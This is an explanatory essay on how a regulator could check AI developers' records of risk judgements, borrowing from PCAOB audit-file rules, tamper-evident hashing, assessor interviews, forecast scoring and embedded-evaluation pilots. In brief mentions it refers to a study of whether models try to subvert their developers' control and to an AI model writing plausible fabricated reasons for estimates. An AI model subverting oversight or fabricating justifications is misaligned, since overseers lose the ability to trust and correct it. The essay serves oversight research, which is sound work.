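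An auditor who approves a company's accounts makes many judgement calls, such as whether a customer will ever pay a large overdue bill. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created by Congress after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, later reads the auditors' files for some of these audits. An AI regulator could review a developer's judgement records in a similar way, but it would have more reason to doubt them, because the developer's own staff would write them, while auditors work for an outside firm.

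### A file that a stranger can follow

The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the standard for audit files, requires a file to contain enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the auditors did, what evidence they found and what they concluded. The reader must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. An experienced auditor is someone who knows auditing and has studied the company's industry, so the file doesn't have to explain the basics. The PCAOB based this requirement on its reading of the rules for government audits. For AI, the equivalent reader might be a biosecurity specialist from another organisation, who should be able to explain from the record of the invented Model K why the panel's estimate ended at 9%.

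AS 1215 requires auditors to write down more when the work requires more judgement. They must keep information that contradicts their conclusion and record how they settled differences of professional opinion. A team member who still disagrees should document the disagreement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise nothing as specific in their frameworks. But even AS 1215 doesn't require auditors to record their first estimates, so an auditor who doubted that a customer would pay, then changed their mind after talking to a colleague, may leave little trace of the doubt.

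Auditors must finish their work and reviews before they release their report. They then have 14 days to assemble the final file, a period that the PCAOB cut from 45 days, according to the Federal Register (2024). After the file closes, nobody may delete anything from it for seven years. People can add material if they give the date, their name and the reason. If the file later proves to have no record of a piece of work, the auditors need other persuasive evidence that they did it, and an oral explanation alone isn't enough.

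If the developer released Model K on 20 March under these rules, its file would close by 3 April. The result of the laboratory trial, due on 25 June, would go in as a dated addition, and nobody could quietly improve the recorded reasons before then. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, a developer may wait to compile its key decisions until the AI Office asks. A 14-day deadline would not add much pressure, since developers already have to deliver a full Model Report no later than about three weeks after release.

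Auditors can still discard material before the file closes, and some have tampered with files afterwards. The Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Auditing Cycle* (2016) describes an alert the PCAOB issued that April about people improperly altering documents in connection with inspections.

An AI developer could guard against both problems by sending the regulator a cryptographic hash of each first estimate on the day it is written. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. The regulator couldn't read the estimate from the hash, but when it later received the file, it could check that nothing had changed since that day. A dishonest developer might prepare two versions and send hashes of both, so the regulator should ask for the file behind every hash.

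### Checking a single decision

A regulator would probably start with the dates. Those in Model K's record are in the right order. The team fixed the question and the cut-off a week before anyone gave an estimate, and the decision came last. If the company had fixed the cut-off on 11 March, after seeing a mean of 9%, it would need to explain why. The regulator should also ask for dates from outside the assessment, such as when the company promised the model to a large customer. Planning a release in advance is normal, but these dates indicate how much a different verdict would have cost the company.

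Auditors often check a published figure by tracing it back to the documents behind it. They also start from a document and look for it in the accounts, to find out what the company left out. Both methods would be useful here. A regulator tracing Anthropic's statement that "none of the participants" thought Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold would look for 16 answers, but one didn't exist. The regulator could also take A2's objection to Model K's written tests and look for it in the Model Report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a related design, in which outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

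Records with correct dates and matching numbers can still mislead. The assessors might have agreed on their figures informally on 7 March and recorded them the next day as their first estimates. The regulator is unlikely to discover this without talking to them.

If the regulator has time to interview only two of the five and picks them at random, it has a 40% chance of speaking to A2, whose change of mind took the mean below the cut-off. It would do better to choose A2 and pick the other person at random. It should ask both to explain their change before showing them what they wrote. A mismatch may only be poor memory, but a detailed explanation that fits the record is reassuring. No manager should be in the room. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies to allow outside evaluators this kind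 of private conversation with staff.

For a few important decisions, the regulator could repeat the judgement by giving outside experts the same question and dossier and asking for private estimates. If five experts averaged 25% for Model K, that wouldn't prove the company's 9% was wrong, because panels can differ widely even with identical material, as the two groups in the SaferAI malware study did. The experts' reasons would be more useful than their average, and the experts might also ask for evidence the company had left out of the dossier.

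### Checks that need many decisions

Changes of mind that all go one way deserve attention but are easy to overinterpret. Four of Model K's five assessors lowered their estimates after the discussion. If each change were as likely to go up as down, at least four out of five would go down about 19% of the time. The mean also normally falls after a discussion when the outliers are high.

The median is a better guide. Model K's median fell from 10% to 7%, but correcting A5's misreading accounts for the whole fall, so a regulator would need to look at many panels. Chance alone would lower the median in at least nine of a developer's ten panels only about 1% of the time. If the regulator saw that pattern, it could then check whether the same people also lower their estimates when they have nothing to gain, for example when they estimate the abilities of a competitor's model.

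Scoring past forecasts also takes many records. A common measure is the Brier score:

B = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability someone gave to event *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If an assessor gives a 90% chance to each of ten events and six happen, the score is 0.33, so the assessor would have done better by answering 50% every time.

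A regulator could assess the process from such records only if they contain predictions that someone can check within months, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard in their first four weeks. Scoring these predictions would help the regulator find overconfident assessors.

### What inspectors of audit files find and miss

PCAOB inspectors often find that auditors didn't have enough evidence for their opinion, which the PCAOB calls a Part I.A deficiency. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) gives a rate of 46% across all the firms inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) gives a combined rate for Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC of 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, while two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates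 of 34% and 33%. The PCAOB chooses most audits because they look risky, so these rates don't show how common bad audits are overall, but they do show that inspectors can often tell from an audit's records when a conclusion lacks support.

Inspectors rarely find that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) reports that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed at the six firms in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. The firms' rates imply that about 39 of those audits were deficient. The Center represents the audit industry and uses the figure to argue that a deficiency seldom means investors received false information. That is probably true, since accounts can be correct even if the auditor didn't check them properly. But inspectors who mainly read files may also miss errors that the files don't show. An AI regulator should likewise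 expect to find many judgements with weak support but few actual mistakes.

Outsiders also struggle to tell whether falling deficiency rates mean better audits or gentler inspectors. EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) gives a more sceptical account. It estimates that the recent trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%, and puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at about one in 14,000. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget and staff.

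The post concedes that its suspicion is speculative. Firms can challenge draft findings before the board, and the law keeps these exchanges secret, so nobody outside knows whether the board removed any findings. A regulator that inspects AI developers' judgements should therefore keep its own records, including which findings it dropped, who dropped them and why.

### How much access the checks require

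Most of these checks depend on access that few outsiders have had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves. At higher levels, auditors have more access, work over a longer period and accept fewer claims without checking them. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

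| Level | Access to the company's decisions | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited, a few weeks to a few months | Written statements, an organisation chart and some interviews | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate, months or more | Decision records, and interviews with staff in several departments | Sloppiness, departures from policy and selective use of favourable results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
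| 3. High, several years | Any decision, and continuing access to internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high, continuous | Full access for several independent teams, with surprise inspections and logs that reveal tampering | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

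Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited level as a minimum for frontier AI and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered the high level very difficult and the highest infeasible. An auditor of judgement records would need at least the moderate level, the lowest that gives access to decision records. Sending hashes to the regulator would also give those few documents some of the tamper protection that the proposal otherwise reserves for the highest level.

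When a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do. A regulator could treat missing first estimates the same way, provided the developer had a clear duty to keep them.

The AI Office is working out who should get this kind of access. At a workshop in July 2026, it and experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal for scoring external evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know their subject, have the skills to assess models, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for that workshop excluded the independent experts whom the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations, so the scoring system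 is for evaluators that developers engage.

A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover embedded evaluation, in which independent outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* from 27 November asks what access evaluators should have, what they may publish, and how they should indicate that a redaction affects their conclusions. Its examples of access include training data, monitoring systems and incident records, but not records of how the developer reached its decisions. The list is illustrative, so participants could propose adding such records.

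OpenAI has already started a pilot of embedded assessments. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

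According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the access appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo secured the right to publicly describe the conditions it worked under, so readers will at least be able to judge how much weight to give its findings.

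Apollo's and Transluce's projects focus on models and tests, not on how OpenAI's staff weigh the results. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Evaluators already working inside the company could sit in on a threshold meeting, or at least read the estimates people wrote before it.

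### Does having to explain a judgement improve it?

Records might help a regulator without improving anyone's judgement. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on people who expected to justify their views. Accountability sometimes reduced biases, sometimes had no effect on them and sometimes increased them. It helped most when people knew before forming an opinion that they would have to explain their reasoning to someone well informed whose view they didn't know.

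AI assessors would meet only some of these conditions. They would know in advance that a regulator might read their reasons, but they could also guess that the regulator prefers caution and their employer prefers a release. They might then emphasise what is acceptable to the people they answer to, instead of what is most accurate. *Do the Right Thing* reports that accountability sometimes had this effect on managers in a simulated meeting, part of an experiment with professionals from advertising agencies.

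Another question is whether people should answer for their reasoning or for their results. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe laboratory research that favours accountability for process, but also see blind spots in it. In a later forecasting tournament, people who answered for their accuracy made better predictions than people who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which made observers more accurate. People who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for their reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for their accuracy.

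This supports scoring assessors' predictions as well as reading their reasons. It is also a reason for caution about catastrophic risks, where a regulator has to rely almost entirely on accountability for process. None of these experiments tested judgement records at an AI company, so it is still a guess that such records would improve its decisions.

A large safety file can do little to prevent a disaster, as the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft type the previous year. In the Nimrod Review (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because those involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was "safe anyway". The contractor had presented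 its work as complete although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

Anyone who had counted the unfinished entries would have found the problem, so more documentation would probably not have helped. Somebody needed to read the existing entries expecting that they might be wrong. The same could happen with judgement records, especially now that an AI model can write plausible reasons for estimates in seconds. A regulator can make fabrication harder by asking for short entries with facts it can check, and by interviewing the people who supposedly wrote them. It also has to avoid punishing companies for recording doubts, because developers will soon leave objections out of their files if including them leads to an investigation and omitting them leads to approval.

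### Lawsuits, secrets and staff time

Companies have good reason to fear that these records will be used in court. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. If someone used Model K to cause harm, the victims' lawyers would want A2's first estimate of 30% and the company's reply that a laboratory trial would take too long. Some lawyers would advise the company never to write such things down.

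But much of this material exists anyway in emails and chat messages, without the reasons that might justify the decision. A record showing that the company considered and answered A2's objection may look better in court than a stray message saying that A2 was worried, though the record could look worse if the answer was poor.

Lawmakers could give some protection to what an AI developer sends its regulator, modelled on the privilege that covers exchanges between audit firms and PCAOB inspectors. Courts could still obtain the developer's own originals, as they can other business documents. Developers would still fear lawsuits, but protecting the originals as well would deprive injured people of what may be their best evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith, and they also want to avoid a gap in liability. Even limited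 secrecy has a drawback, since it is why outsiders can't find out what happened to the PCAOB's draft findings.

Trade secrets and security are easier to handle, because estimates and objections are usually less sensitive than the model. A developer can put dangerous details, such as the steps of a pathogen scenario, in an annex that only cleared staff may read. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors read sensitive material at the company's offices or on monitored devices. They also point to the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

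RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), based on workshops and consultation with 39 experts, sets out the risks of different kinds of access and ways to reduce them. Its approach suggests matching the protection to the material instead of guarding every document as strictly as the model's weights. Some caution is still needed, because a frank list of doubts about a safeguard could help an attacker get around it.

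Staff time is scarcest just before a release. Ten full records would take under 20 hours to write, at less than two hours each, and several people would share the work. The developer could do the filing afterwards, as auditors do. It would have to arrange the panels and answer objections before the release, but a careful company would do much of that anyway.

Regulators have too few experts to read every record. Suppose a developer writes 50 full records a year and five have serious faults. If the AI Office reads five at random, it has a 42% chance of opening at least one of the faulty ones, and if it reads ten, the chance is 69%. Reading ten from each of twelve such developers would mean 120 records a year, or between three and four for each of the 36 people in its evaluation unit. The office could improve its chances of finding faults by choosing some records for their importance, as the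 PCAOB does, while choosing enough at random that a developer can't predict which ones will be read.

Outside auditors could read more of the records, but whoever pays them may influence them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to move away from direct financial dependence on the companies they audit, and propose a body like the PCAOB to oversee them. That body would also need AI experts, and would have to recruit them from the same small pool as the developers, the auditors and the AI Office.
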